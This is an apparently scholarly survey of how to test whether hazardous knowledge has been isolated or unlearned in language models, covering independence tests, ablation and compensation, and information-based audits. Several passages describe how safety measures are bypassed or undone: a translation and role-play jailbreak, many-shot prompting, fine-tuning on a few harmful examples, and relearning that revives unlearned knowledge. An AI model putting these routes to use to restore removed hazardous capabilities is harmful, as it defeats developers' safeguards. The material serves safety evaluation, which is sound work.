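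### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters concluded that a good test should depend on assumptions that researchers know how to judge. Their test, the generalised covariance measure (GCM), depends on how well M predicts H and Y on average, which is an ordinary prediction problem.

1. Predict H from M, and separately Y from M, using any regression method.
2. For each question, subtract the predictions from the actual values. The differences are the residuals, the parts of H and Y that M does not predict.
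3. Multiply the two residuals for each question. Call the product P.
4. Calculate T = √n × (average of P) / (standard deviation of P).

If Y ⟂ H | M holds and the regressions are good enough, T follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

In the linear network with a leak of 0.2, the product has an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.77, so about 470 questions give an 80% chance of detecting the leak. Detecting a moderate leak therefore takes far fewer questions than ruling out small ones.

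The GCM improves on partial correlation by dividing by the standard deviation of the products of the residuals, which measures their variation directly. Shah and Peters give an example in which H and Y are each M times a separate, independent noise term. Both residuals are large when M is large, but their signs are unrelated. A test on the partial correlation underestimates how much the average product varies, and gives false alarms about 26% of the time instead of 5%.

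The main condition is that the product of the two mean squared prediction errors shrinks faster than 1/n. This holds if each error shrinks faster than 1/√n, which many regression methods achieve. The product matters because a mistake in predicting H biases the result only where the prediction of Y is also wrong. The condition is still demanding for an equivalence test with a small margin. If both predictions are typically off by 0.1 in the same direction, the average product shifts by 0.01, which is the whole margin.

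Shah and Peters also prove that, when the regressions are fitted on separate data, the average product estimates the average conditional covariance with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. A researcher can therefore calculate a confidence interval for this covariance and compare the interval with a margin. But Shah and Peters generally recommend fitting and testing on the same data because this usually controls false alarms better.

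The test has a version for several variables, which suits four-option questions. For both H and Y, the researcher codes each option as a separate variable, 1 if chosen and 0 if not. This gives 16 values of T, and the test compares the largest with what simulation predicts under independence.

The GCM can miss two kinds of dependence. First, if Y is a continuous score, H may change Y's spread without changing its average. This can't happen when Y records a choice between two options, because two-valued variables with zero covariance are independent. The second kind can occur with any test set. The GCM averages the covariance over all values of M, so if R pushes towards the right answer when M is positive and equally hard towards the wrong one when M is negative, the average is zero. More data doesn't help, because the quantity being estimated is itself zero.

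### Kernel tests and their false alarms

Kernel tests are meant to detect such patterns. The best-known, the kernel-based conditional independence test (KCI), compares many smooth functions of the residuals and gives extra weight to pairs of questions with similar values of M. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the GCM is nearly a special case of KCI in which all pairs get equal weight. In one of the paper's simulations, the covariance of the residuals follows a sine wave as the conditioning variable changes, and averages to zero. The GCM cannot detect this dependence, but KCI can if the range over which it treats values as similar fits the wave. If the range is too long, positive and negative stretches cancel, and if it is too short, it covers too little data.

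False alarms are the bigger problem. In simulations with several conditioning variables and a nominal rate of 5%, He and colleagues found false-alarm rates of 21% when the same variable drove both the predictions and the dependence the test was looking for, and 10% when these were separate. Regression errors caused this. Predictions of H and Y tend to be wrong in the same places, so their residuals are related even when H and Y are conditionally independent. Choosing the range that makes the test most powerful can make this worse, because the test may become most sensitive to these errors. The problem appeared with 200 training examples and disappeared with 1,000.

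This conflicts with the need for large samples. As the number of test questions grows, the test's threshold shrinks. If the regressions don't improve, their errors eventually exceed the threshold, and the test flags every network. A developer who collects 86,000 prompts to meet a narrow margin must therefore also make the regressions much more accurate, which could be difficult when they condition on a long vector of activations.

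### Newer tests

Much recent work replaces the regressions with neural networks that generate artificial data. *Doubly Robust Conditional Independence Testing with Generative Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trains one network to produce plausible values of H given M and another to produce plausible values of Y given M, then compares the artificial data with the real data. As with the GCM, only the product of the two networks' errors has to shrink quickly. An earlier method that trained a single generator needed its error to shrink faster than 1/√n, which is impossible even in simple linear regression.

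The test by Nguyen and colleagues checks for changes anywhere in a variable's distribution. It fits one model that predicts the distribution of, say, Y from M alone and another that can also use H, then measures how much H improves the predictions at each level, from the lowest values to the highest. Improvements in opposite directions don't cancel. To estimate how much improvement would occur by chance, the test replaces H with artificial values drawn from an estimate of its distribution given M. The guarantee against false alarms holds only if that estimate is exactly right.

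Duong, Hoang and Nguyen (2025), in *Amortized Conditional Independence Testing*, train a transformer on synthetic datasets to judge whether a whole dataset shows conditional independence. They compute p-values by comparing the transformer's score for that dataset with its scores for synthetic datasets in which conditional independence holds. The p-values are therefore reliable only if activations recorded from a language model resemble the synthetic data, and activations that are exact functions of a prompt may not resemble it.

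Many tests also lose power as the number of conditioning variables grows. *Multiscale Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel Scanning for Conditional Dependency* (2026) found a severe loss in most of the methods it compared, but not in the GCM. Its own method, which divides the data into groups at several scales, controlled false alarms with 800 samples at every dimension tested and separated dependent from independent datasets almost perfectly with 1,600 or more. *Empirically Calibrated Conditional Independence Tests* (2026) instead corrects the false-alarm rate of an existing test. With 200 samples and ten conditioning variables, the correction worked well but reduced the test's power somewhat.

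Even with better methods, a researcher needs about four times as many questions to find a leak half as large. This follows from a result in *Conditional Independence Testing for Random Objects via Generative Models* (2026), which analyses dependence that weakens as the sample size n grows. If the dependence weakens more slowly than 1/√n, the test eventually always finds it, and if it weakens faster, the test ends up no better than chance.

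## What does switching a component off show?

A researcher who can run the network can set M's activations directly and observe the output, instead of relying on different questions to produce different values of M. This requires no assumption about how H and Y depend on M, and no two questions need to share the same M. Ruling out a small leak still takes thousands of prompts, because the researcher has to measure accuracy after the change.

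### Total, direct and indirect effects

A researcher pairs a two-option question with a copy that lists the options in reverse order. The wording is the same but the right answer moves, so H is +1 in one prompt and −1 in the other. The researcher runs the network on both prompts and swaps activations between the runs.

- The total effect of H is the change in Y from one prompt to the other.
- The indirect effect through M is the change in Y when the network reads the first prompt with M's activations copied from the second. Everything after M responds to the copied values.
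- The direct effect is the change in Y when the network reads the second prompt with M's activations copied from the first. It includes every route that avoids M.

In the linear network with a leak of 0.2, moving H from −1 to +1 while holding the noise fixed has a total effect of 2.4, of which 2.0 goes through M and 0.4 is direct. Dividing the direct effect by the change in H, which is 2, gives the leak of 0.2.

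*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces how such measurements became common in neural network research from about 2020. Earlier work relied on probes and often did not check whether the network used the information a probe found.

In a nonlinear network, the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. In the Backup network, the output follows M whenever M gives a signal, so copying M from the other prompt flips the answer. The direct effect is zero even though R holds a complete second copy. Researchers can expose that copy only by ablating M, which removes its signal entirely. Zero ablation sets the activations to zero, mean ablation sets them to their average over many prompts, and resample ablation copies them from an unrelated prompt.

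### Setting M and selecting on M

The earlier false alarm arose from comparing only questions with the same value of M, which linked the right answer to the longer option. Setting M to zero on every question creates no such link, because it cuts the arrows into M and M is no longer a collider.

| Network | True leak | Covariance of H and Y among questions with the same M | Covariance of H and Y with M set to zero |
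|---|---|---|---|
| Leak through R | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| No leak, but U affects both M and Y | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

A shared cause can't mask a leak in an ablation test either, because the masking also depended on selecting questions by their value of M, which ablation doesn't do. But ablation doesn't remove a preference for long options, so if the correct options tend to be longer, the comparison with a reference model is still needed.

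### Necessary, sufficient and empty

Researchers often treat three different findings as evidence of where a capability is.

- M is necessary if ablating it removes the capability.
- M is sufficient if restoring it alone brings the capability back.
- R is empty if no setting of R produces the capability without M, beyond what a reference model can do.

Suppose a network stores all its virology knowledge in R, and M is a switch that lets that knowledge reach the output. Ablating M removes the capability and restoring M brings it back, so M is necessary and sufficient in these experiments. But M contains no virology knowledge, and anyone who has the weights can build another switch.

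Isolation requires R to be empty if the developer releases the weights, and M to be necessary on every prompt if users can only send prompts. Neither case requires sufficiency.

Tests of sufficiency and necessity can also give different results in real models. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports that transplanting activations restored a lost skill in 19 of 32 cases. But mean-ablating up to 256 of the activation coordinates most useful to a probe for detecting the skill left accuracy on the skill unchanged in all 32.

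A stricter test of sufficiency keeps M and ablates everything around it. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) does this for small groups of neurons by zeroing the other MLP neurons in the same layers, except for a few that are always active. As a control, it also zeroes the group itself. If the model still makes the same prediction, those layers didn't matter for the prompt, and the first result is not evidence that the group is sufficient.

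No single ablation can show that R is empty, because that claim covers every setting of R. A researcher can only try many settings, including other prompts and further training. Training on harmless data is especially informative, and it revealed what RMU had left in Qwen3.5. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tried this on image classifiers that had unlearned particular examples. Accuracy on those examples rose from around 50% to nearly 100% after training on the retained images alone.

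### Compensation by later components

A duplicate in R can hide the effect of deleting M, and so can later components that change their behaviour in response. Wang and colleagues reported such "backup" attention heads in GPT-2 Small in 2022. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters in *The Hydra Effect* (2023).

If the component is treated as the starting cause, the total effect of ablating it is the whole change in the output. The direct effect is the change that would occur if every other component kept its original activations. When the total effect is smaller than the direct effect, later components have compensated for some of the loss.

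McGrath and colleagues ablated each layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the expected word. Late MLPs, which normally lower that word's score, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training, caused this kind of compensation, but this model was trained without dropout.

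Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models from several families compensate when a single attention head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, the step that divides activations by their overall size. Removing a head usually reduces that size, so the division makes the remaining contributions larger.

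The newest studies differ on what happens when a component is switched off. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes dormant backups. GPT-2 Small has three heads that help it complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Ablating all three reduces the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from ablating each head separately.

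Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that the compensating components were already active. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two core neurons carried 53–57% of the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps between their values on the two statements and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed:

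contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the core's signal, which is 1 in the intact network, 0 with no signal and −1 with the opposite signal. "Own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal, so it must arrive by another route. The slope γ was reliably different from zero in 68 of the 81 units. In 52 of those it was negative, meaning that the unit always opposes the core. Ablating the core also removes this opposition, which looks like repair. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the strengths in between fairly well, so the units don't seem to switch on at a threshold. The evidence covers one task and one word of output, plus a smaller test on the GPT-2 heads.

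For isolation, the two explanations have very different consequences. Suppose that M adds 1.0 to the right answer's score.

| Rest of the network | Score with M | Score without M | Apparent compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backup adds 0.7 once M is gone | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A counterweight subtracts 0.7 while M is present | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

The score falls by 0.3 in both networks, so a researcher who looked only at the fall would measure the same compensation in each. But only the network with the backup still has the hazardous knowledge. Real networks probably contain both backups and counterweights. Counterweights alone can't explain GPT-2's result with names, because if its other parts had only opposed the three heads, it would not have kept 89% of its lead when those heads were switched off.

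An ablated model's score already includes the effects of any compensation in the network users receive, so compensation doesn't make the model look safer than it is. The risk comes from testing the parts of R one at a time while M still works. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can then be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component, even to someone who knows its activations, gradients and the effect of ablating it.

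Their remedy is to ablate M first, then each part of R as well, and look for parts whose effect has grown. On the GPT-2 heads, this ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly searches for a new circuit after removing the original one. It found no strong, compact replacement in any of four models, but such a search could miss a backup spread thinly over many connections.

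### Values that the network never produces

Zero is a natural choice for deletion but may be an extreme value for a neuron. Suppose that M is 5 when the first option is right and 3 when the second is, and that R also carries the answer more weakly:

Y = (M − 4) + 0.5H

The model picks the first option if Y is positive. With M set to zero, Y is −3.5 or −4.5, so the model always picks the second option and scores 50%. With M set to 4, halfway between its normal values, Y is 0.5 or −0.5 and the model scores 100%. Zero ablation hid a complete leak because it shifted Y far enough to make it negative in both cases.

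In Ahmad and colleagues' terms, zero ablation set λ to −4 on half the questions and 4 on the other half. Mean ablation can go wrong in the same way. If M averages 4 overall but is 4.6 and 4.4 on a pair of questions, mean ablation gives λ = −5 for the question with the higher value.

The way a component is switched off matters more in some cases than in others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits of neurons were about equally necessary under zero and mean ablation. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026), mean-ablating the neurons chosen for detecting AI-written text lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of six text generators, about as little as ablating random neurons. But the chosen neurons proved partly necessary in a test that kept activations within their normal range.

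A developer who plans to ship the model with M at zero should test it at zero, but anyone with the weights can replace that zero with another constant without knowing any virology. The developer should therefore also test the model with M set to its average and to several values from real prompts, and judge the model by the highest test score. It would also help to look at the model's scores as well as its choices, since Y in the example still rises and falls with H.

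### General damage

Ablation can also lower a hazardous-knowledge score by damaging a different ability. If M helps the model compare four options, removing it will lower the virology score to chance, 25%, regardless of how much virology knowledge R contains. Testing the model on other subjects in the same format, or on open-ended virology questions, will detect this.

The usual control is to ablate random parts of equal size, but most random parts matter very little, so M can easily look special by comparison. A better control also matches the damage. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) studies a model that gave broadly harmful answers after training on bad medical advice. Removing one direction from its activations cut such answers from about 21% to 10%. Removing random directions, chosen to affect the coherence of its text equally, left them near 22%.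 Gong and colleagues similarly searched 5,000 random trios of heads for the 16 most like the original three in depth and in the damage caused by ablation. When they ablated these trios, their method no longer found the backups.

When M is a direction rather than a set of neurons, ablating it may not remove the information. A probe uses one direction, but other directions can carry the same information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends training a new probe on the ablated activations before drawing conclusions about necessity.

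### Components that retrieve a fact and components that report it

Many methods choose M by the size of its effect on the output. This can favour components that carry an answer to the output over those that retrieve it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared unlearning facts in these two kinds of component in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

Their main dataset links 1,567 athletes to basketball, baseball or football. To find the components that retrieve the sport, they trained probes on every layer and chose the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly, roughly layers 2 to 8. For CounterFact, a second dataset of mixed facts, they first found the components that write the answer to the output, then the MLPs that feed them. They compared these "fact lookup" components with ones chosen by two output-tracing methods. One method swaps activations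 and the other estimates the result of swapping them, and both rank components by the change in the output. They then restricted training to the chosen components.

The table shows how often models still gave the right sport after unlearning every basketball player.

| Components that training could change | Original question format | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Output tracing (attribution patching) | 0% | 77% |
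| Output tracing (causal tracing) | 20% | 85% |
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11% |
| Random components | 95% | 82% |
| All MLPs | 0% | 28% |
| Whole model | 0% | 20% |

After unlearning with attribution patching, the model never gave the right sport in the original format but usually picked it from a list of four. The methods all scored 60% to 61% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Guo and colleagues also trained models to assign wrong sports to 16 or 64 athletes, then retrained them on the true sports of half. One athlete's sport is little help in predicting another's, so any recovery on the other half probably came from knowledge still in the network. Models edited using output tracing recovered up to 63% of the forgotten facts, compared with about 20% for models edited using fact lookup. Probes could also identify the true sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited using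 output tracing.

The case against output tracing is stronger than the case for fact lookup. Training the whole model, all the MLPs or random components was competitive with fact lookup on relearning. On CounterFact, no more than 7% returned under any method, so the methods can't be distinguished on that test. Still, a developer who picks M because ablating it has a large effect may select the part that outputs hazardous answers and leave the part that retrieves them in R.

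### Harmful responses and factual knowledge

A much smaller intervention produced a similar split. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, set individual weights to zero in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, all trained to refuse harmful requests. They disabled the refusals, collected harmful responses, and scored each weight:

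importance = weight × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the harmful responses. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly minus the weight's importance score, so a weight with a large negative score helps to produce those responses. Orgad and colleagues removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. They removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

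Removing the top-ranked weights made harmful responses much rarer under most of the attacks tested. Under an attack that combined translation with a role-playing jailbreak, the average harmfulness of responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from between 0.15 and 0.34 to 0.002 or less. General abilities mostly survived, with the largest loss in following instructions. Removing random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network changed almost nothing. Removing the next-ranked weights reduced harmfulness less than removing the top-ranked ones.

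Orgad and colleagues conclude that these weights are necessary but not sufficient, because a model that keeps only them collapses. But whether the weights were necessary depended on the prompt. When Llama's prompt contained 16 invented exchanges in which the model complied with harmful requests, harmfulness was 0.245 in the pruned model and 0.218 in the original. The pruned Qwen models stayed below 0.05 however many exchanges the prompt contained.

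After pruning, the rest of the network could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful responses, although some looked like harmful instructions but had no usable content.

As a control, Orgad and colleagues applied the same procedure to the weights most responsible for answering trivia questions. In all three models, reducing factual accuracy also reduced the generation of harmful text, roughly in proportion. The method could therefore separate harmful generation from general ability, but not from factual knowledge.

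Hazardous knowledge consists largely of facts, so this result is evidence against finding virology in a small removable part of an ordinary model. It isn't decisive, because the experiment didn't compare one subject with another. Trivia covers nearly every subject, and removing it probably damages components that all factual recall uses. Virology might be easier to separate from history than facts in general are from everything else.

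Training also affected how separable the harmful responses were. Pruning that lowered trivia accuracy by at most five percentage points cut harmfulness by 92% in the Llama model trained to refuse, but by only 48% in the version before that training. A developer who wants hazardous facts in a removable part may therefore have to put them there during training instead of looking for them afterwards.

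## Can information measures find knowledge left after unlearning?

Ablation and accuracy tests measure a network's output, which can change while nearly all of the network stays the same. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) showed this in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, using an image classifier from which one of ten classes was to be removed. They retrained only the last layer, for 6.2 seconds, so that it never chose that class. The result beat five published unlearning methods on a standard privacy test and came second in how closely its outputs resembled a retrained model's. Yet every earlier layer still processed images of that class exactly as before. Researchers have therefore tried to measure what information the inner activations still contain, whether or not it affects the output.

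### Probes and bits

A linear probe turns a weighted sum of activations into a probability, such as the probability that a statement is true. Mutual information puts the result in bits. It starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty. For a label that takes one value with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, the entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The mutual information between a label F and activations Z is the amount by which knowing Z reduces the entropy of F:

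I(F; Z) = entropy(F) − entropy(F given Z)

If F is as uncertain as a fair coin and a probe predicts it correctly from the activations 90% of the time, at most h(0.1) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activations contain at least 0.53 bits of information about F.

Mutual information is zero only when two variables are independent, so it detects dependence that covariance misses, including exclusive-or. But full mutual information is useless for comparing language models, because activations that identify the prompt also determine the right answer, even in a model never trained on the subject.

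In practice, researchers estimate usable information, the amount that a chosen family of decoders can extract. *Redundant Information Neural Estimation* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how this differs from mutual information with the example of encryption, which preserves mutual information but can reduce usable information. A linear probe estimates only what linear decoders can use, so a more flexible probe may find more.

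A network can hold plenty of usable information that is missing from its output. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a model's last step, which multiplies the final activations by a matrix to get a score for each token. Suppose a secret moves the activations in a direction that raises every token's score by the same amount. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so they don't change, and the output contains no information about the secret, however much the activations hold. This is another example of a Locked network, with the last layer as the lock. If the scores move slightly unevenly, the output's information is at most ε² times the variance of the secret's signal, where ε measures the unevenness.

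### Comparing a model before and after unlearning

Let B be a model's activations on some text before unlearning, and U its activations on the same text afterwards. Partial information decomposition divides what B and U together reveal about a label F into four parts:

- Unique to B: available from B but not from U.
- Unique to U: available from U but not from B.
- Redundant: available from either.
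- Synergistic: available only from the two combined, as with exclusive-or.

These parts satisfy three equations:

I(F; B and U) = unique to B + unique to U + redundant + synergistic

I(F; B) = unique to B + redundant

I(F; U) = unique to U + redundant

Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so researchers have to define one of the parts separately, and their definitions disagree. For example, if a light comes on only when two fair coins both land heads, each coin alone provides 0.31 bits of information about the light, and the two together provide 0.81. Kleinman and colleagues note that the redundancy may be anything from 0 to 0.31 bits, depending on how strict the definition is. If the redundancy is 0, each coin has 0.31 bits of unique information and the synergy is 0.19 bits. If it is 0.31, neither coin has unique information and the synergy is 0.5 bits.

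### The audit by Goel, Ritter and Gurevych

In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) applied this decomposition to five unlearning methods. Their main benchmark was TOFU, which tests facts about fictitious authors. Because these authors are invented, a reference model can be made with little compute by fine-tuning only on the authors to be kept. However, facts learned in a short fine-tuning run may be easier to remove than virology absorbed throughout pretraining.

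The audit has five steps.

1. Set F = 1 for text in the forget set (the material to be unlearned) and F = 0 for other text.
2. Run each text through the model before and after unlearning, and record the final hidden layer as B and U.
3. Train one linear probe to predict F from B and another to predict it from U. Training minimises the average of their prediction errors, plus a penalty β times the average gap between their predictions.
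4. Subtract the average prediction error, in bits, from the entropy of F. The result estimates the redundant information, which Goel and colleagues call residual knowledge.
5. Subtract the residual knowledge from I(F; B). This gives the information unique to B, which they call unlearned knowledge.

The penalty in step 3 makes this a measure of shared information. If only B contains a clue, the first probe gains little by using it, because the second probe can't match the resulting prediction.

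The table gives the results for Llama with 8 billion parameters. Forget quality is TOFU's usual score, and higher is supposed to be better. Gradient ascent trains the model to get the forget set wrong, and gradient difference adds ordinary training on the material to be kept. NPO and SimNPO treat the answers to be forgotten as responses a user rejected.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) | Sum (bits) |
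|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | – | 0.002 | – |

On Llama, residual knowledge and forget quality rank the methods in nearly the same order. The rankings differ more on Gemma, where RMU had lower forget quality than NPO (0.56 versus 0.73) but less than a third as much residual knowledge.

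I added the last column's figures from the other two, and they don't behave as they should.

By the second equation, each sum equals I(F; B), which depends only on the original model. The sums should therefore be the same for all five methods, but they range from 0.63 to 0.89. Part of the audit's reported values must come from the estimation, and the 0.26-bit difference is as large as NPO's entire residual score.

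Residual knowledge also correlated with the success of attempts to recover the forgotten material, at 0.45 to 0.71 depending on the model and the kind of attempt. The correlations were lower for a standard test of whether a model has seen a text, at 0.24 to 0.51. The paper labels these figures correlations in its table but regression coefficients in its text. If they are correlations, residual knowledge accounts for 20% to 50% of the variation in success.

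### High scores and low scores

A linear probe can miss information, so Goel and colleagues treat their residual knowledge score as a lower bound. A high score is therefore enough to fail a model. They also suggest that a score near zero could become "a robust certificate of unlearning", but a lower bound can't provide one because the model may still contain information the probe missed.

Even a failing score must be compared with a retrained reference model's score, because a high score shows only that information about F is easy to extract. A high score is evidence that unlearning failed if the retrained model's score is low.

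The estimate can also exceed the redundancy under some definitions, so it is not always a lower bound. In one of Kleinman and colleagues' examples, the second source is a copy of the first with a small chance of error. The strictest definition gives a redundancy of 0 bits, a looser one gives 0.99 bits, and their estimator gave 0.984 bits. The estimate was high because a finite penalty β lets the probes disagree slightly.

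Moreover, U can hold information about F even when redundancy is zero. By the third equation, I(F; U) also includes the part unique to U, which the audit's headline score leaves out. The published figures limit the size of that part. If F has an entropy of 1 bit, the four parts can't add up to more than 1 bit. For RMU on Llama, unlearned and residual knowledge account for 0.89 bits, leaving at most 0.11 unique to U, so U could hold up to 0.19 bits in all. After gradient ascent, it could hold up to 0.78. Someone who has only the unlearned model can use everything in U, so I(F; U) is the better number to report.

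### Fano's inequality for two labels

To connect information with prediction errors, Goel and colleagues cite Fano's inequality, which they print as

P(error) ≥ [entropy(F) − I(F; Z) − log 2] / log 2

A two-valued label has an entropy of at most log 2. The right-hand side is therefore never above zero, and the inequality states only that the error rate is not negative. For two values, the version that works is

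h(P(error)) ≥ entropy(F) − I(F; Z)

with both sides in bits. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting-MarI*, prove an equivalent limit on the accuracy of the best possible detector.

With two equally common labels, 0.41 bits allow at most 86% accuracy, 0.08 bits allow 66%, and 0.002 bits allow 53%. If RMU's model holds the extra 0.11 bits, its maximum accuracy rises from 66% to 75%. The corrected inequality also supports the inference Goel and colleagues wanted to make, because a probe with a low error rate implies substantial information.

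### Membership and answers

The audit's label records whether a text belongs to the forget set, not whether the model knows the answer. Questions about a fictitious author usually name the author, so a probe could learn to recognise the 20 names in a forget set even if the model had lost every fact about them. Conversely, a model could answer every question even if its activations for forgotten and retained authors were hard to tell apart.

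This makes the retrained model's score of 0.002 surprising. That model was trained on one group of authors and not the other, and Rathi and Radford's filtered models easily separated familiar from unfamiliar text. RMU's low score is also surprising, because RMU trains a model to produce unusual activations on the forget set, which should make membership easier to detect. Both results are worth replicating with other layers and kinds of probe.

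Whether an answer is correct is a better label for hazardous knowledge than the question's topic. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one, then trains a probe at every layer to distinguish the two pairings. Because the question is the same in both, the probe can't use its topic to tell them apart.

Reisizadeh and colleagues test whether a probe can generate the answer as free text. They train a new output layer on each layer's activations, using 80% of the forget set, and test it on the other 20%. On WMDP's biology questions, RMU had the lowest multiple-choice score of the methods compared, at 31.2% against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. But RMU leaked more than those methods when the new output layers generated free text. A model can fail a multiple-choice test just by ranking the four options badly, even if its activations still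 support a written answer.

But a new output layer has many weights, and training it on hazardous answers may teach it some of the subject. On TOFU, what it learns from one answer about an author could help it with another about the same author. Running the same probe on a retrained model would separate what the probe learned in training from knowledge left in the unlearned model.

### Scoring one component at a time

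Goel and colleagues audited whole layers of activations. They left locating the information to future work, for which they suggested repeating the audit layer by layer or head by head.

Such an audit could compare each component before and after unlearning, with the right answer H as the label. High redundancy would identify a component from which probes could read the answer both times. To test isolation within a single network, a researcher would instead use M and R as the two sources. Redundant information would then be information about H that both parts carry, and information unique to R would be information about H that M lacks. An adversary who receives the network without M still has both kinds, which add up to I(H; R). The researcher should compare this sum with I(H; R) in a reference model.

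The table applies this to five small networks on a two-option test. Each part that carries the answer is right 90% of the time, which gives 0.53 bits of information.

| Network | Bits in M | Bits in R | Bits in R with M ablated | Does R store the knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate: M and R both retrieve the answer | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | yes |
| Relay: R passes on the answer that M retrieves | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 | no |
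| Dormant backup: R retrieves it only without M | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | yes |
| Switch: R retrieves it only when M is on | 0 | 0.53 | 0 | yes |
| Split: two components of R hold it jointly, as in exclusive-or | 0.53 | 0 in each | 0 in each | yes |

The duplicate and the relay have identical scores in the intact network, although R is harmless in the relay. Ablating M and measuring again distinguishes them and also reveals the dormant backup. The switch remains undetected because its knowledge is in R's weights and no longer produces any activity. Detecting the split requires examining both components together with a nonlinear probe.

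None of these scores shows whether the output uses the information. Kleinman and colleagues say that the redundancy estimator gives only the total overlap between two sources, not which features overlap.

### Transplanting activations

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, replace the probe with the original model itself. They copy one layer's activations from the unlearned model into the original and record how much the log-probability of the right answer falls. They then do the same with activations from a retrained model. For each layer, the score is

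erasure = fall with the unlearned model's activations / fall with the retrained model's activations

They limit this to between 0 and 1 and average it over the layers, giving more weight to layers where the retrained model's activations cause a larger fall. A result of 1 means the knowledge is as absent as in the retrained model, and 0 means it is intact.

Lee and colleagues compared 20 measures using 30 models trained on TOFU's forget set and 30 trained without it. Their transplant score correctly ranked pairs with one model from each group 97% of the time. The best passive measure of the inner layers, which converts activations directly into token scores with fixed output weights, reached 93%. For one forgotten answer, "historical fiction", the passive measure gave an erasure of 0.80, but the transplant gave 0.21. Unlearning had changed the form of the information so that the fixed weights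 could no longer decode it, but the original model's later layers still could.

*TULIP* (2026) points out that a transplant can also mislead when the receiving model already knows a fact, because that model's later layers may complete the fact without help from the transplanted activations. Lee and colleagues' second transplant partly controls for this by feeding the retrained model's activations into the same later layers.

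Studies of unlearning now commonly compare unlearned models with retrained ones. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses a population of retrained models and finds that models whose outputs suggest successful unlearning can have internal representations far from those of that population. However, a detectable difference can be too small to matter. *RULER* (2026) reports statistically significant traces after all four approximate methods it tested, but on tabular data the traces were only about 0.001 in size, and it found no exploitable risk for a classifier that hides its inner layers.

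### Disagreement about RMU

In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited 398 public models that had unlearned part of TOFU. When a model did not answer a question with the forgotten name, they checked whether that name was among the ten tokens its middle and later layers ranked highest. They scaled the result so that 0 matched a retrained model and 1 matched the original. The median was 0.69, and 85% of the models scored above the retrained level.

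RMU's median was 0.88, among the highest of the eight methods, whereas Goel and colleagues had ranked it best. NPO's median was 0. The two audits used different labels and readouts, but RMU's settings also matter. Song and colleagues found some RMU models with scores of 0.05 and others with 0.59. After further training on some of the forgotten authors, the models scoring 0.05 recovered 0% of the facts about the other authors, while those scoring 0.59 recovered 70%. A single RMU score therefore describes only one configuration. It is easy to end up with a bad one, as shown by RMU-treated Qwen3.5, which rebounded after training that included almost no biology.

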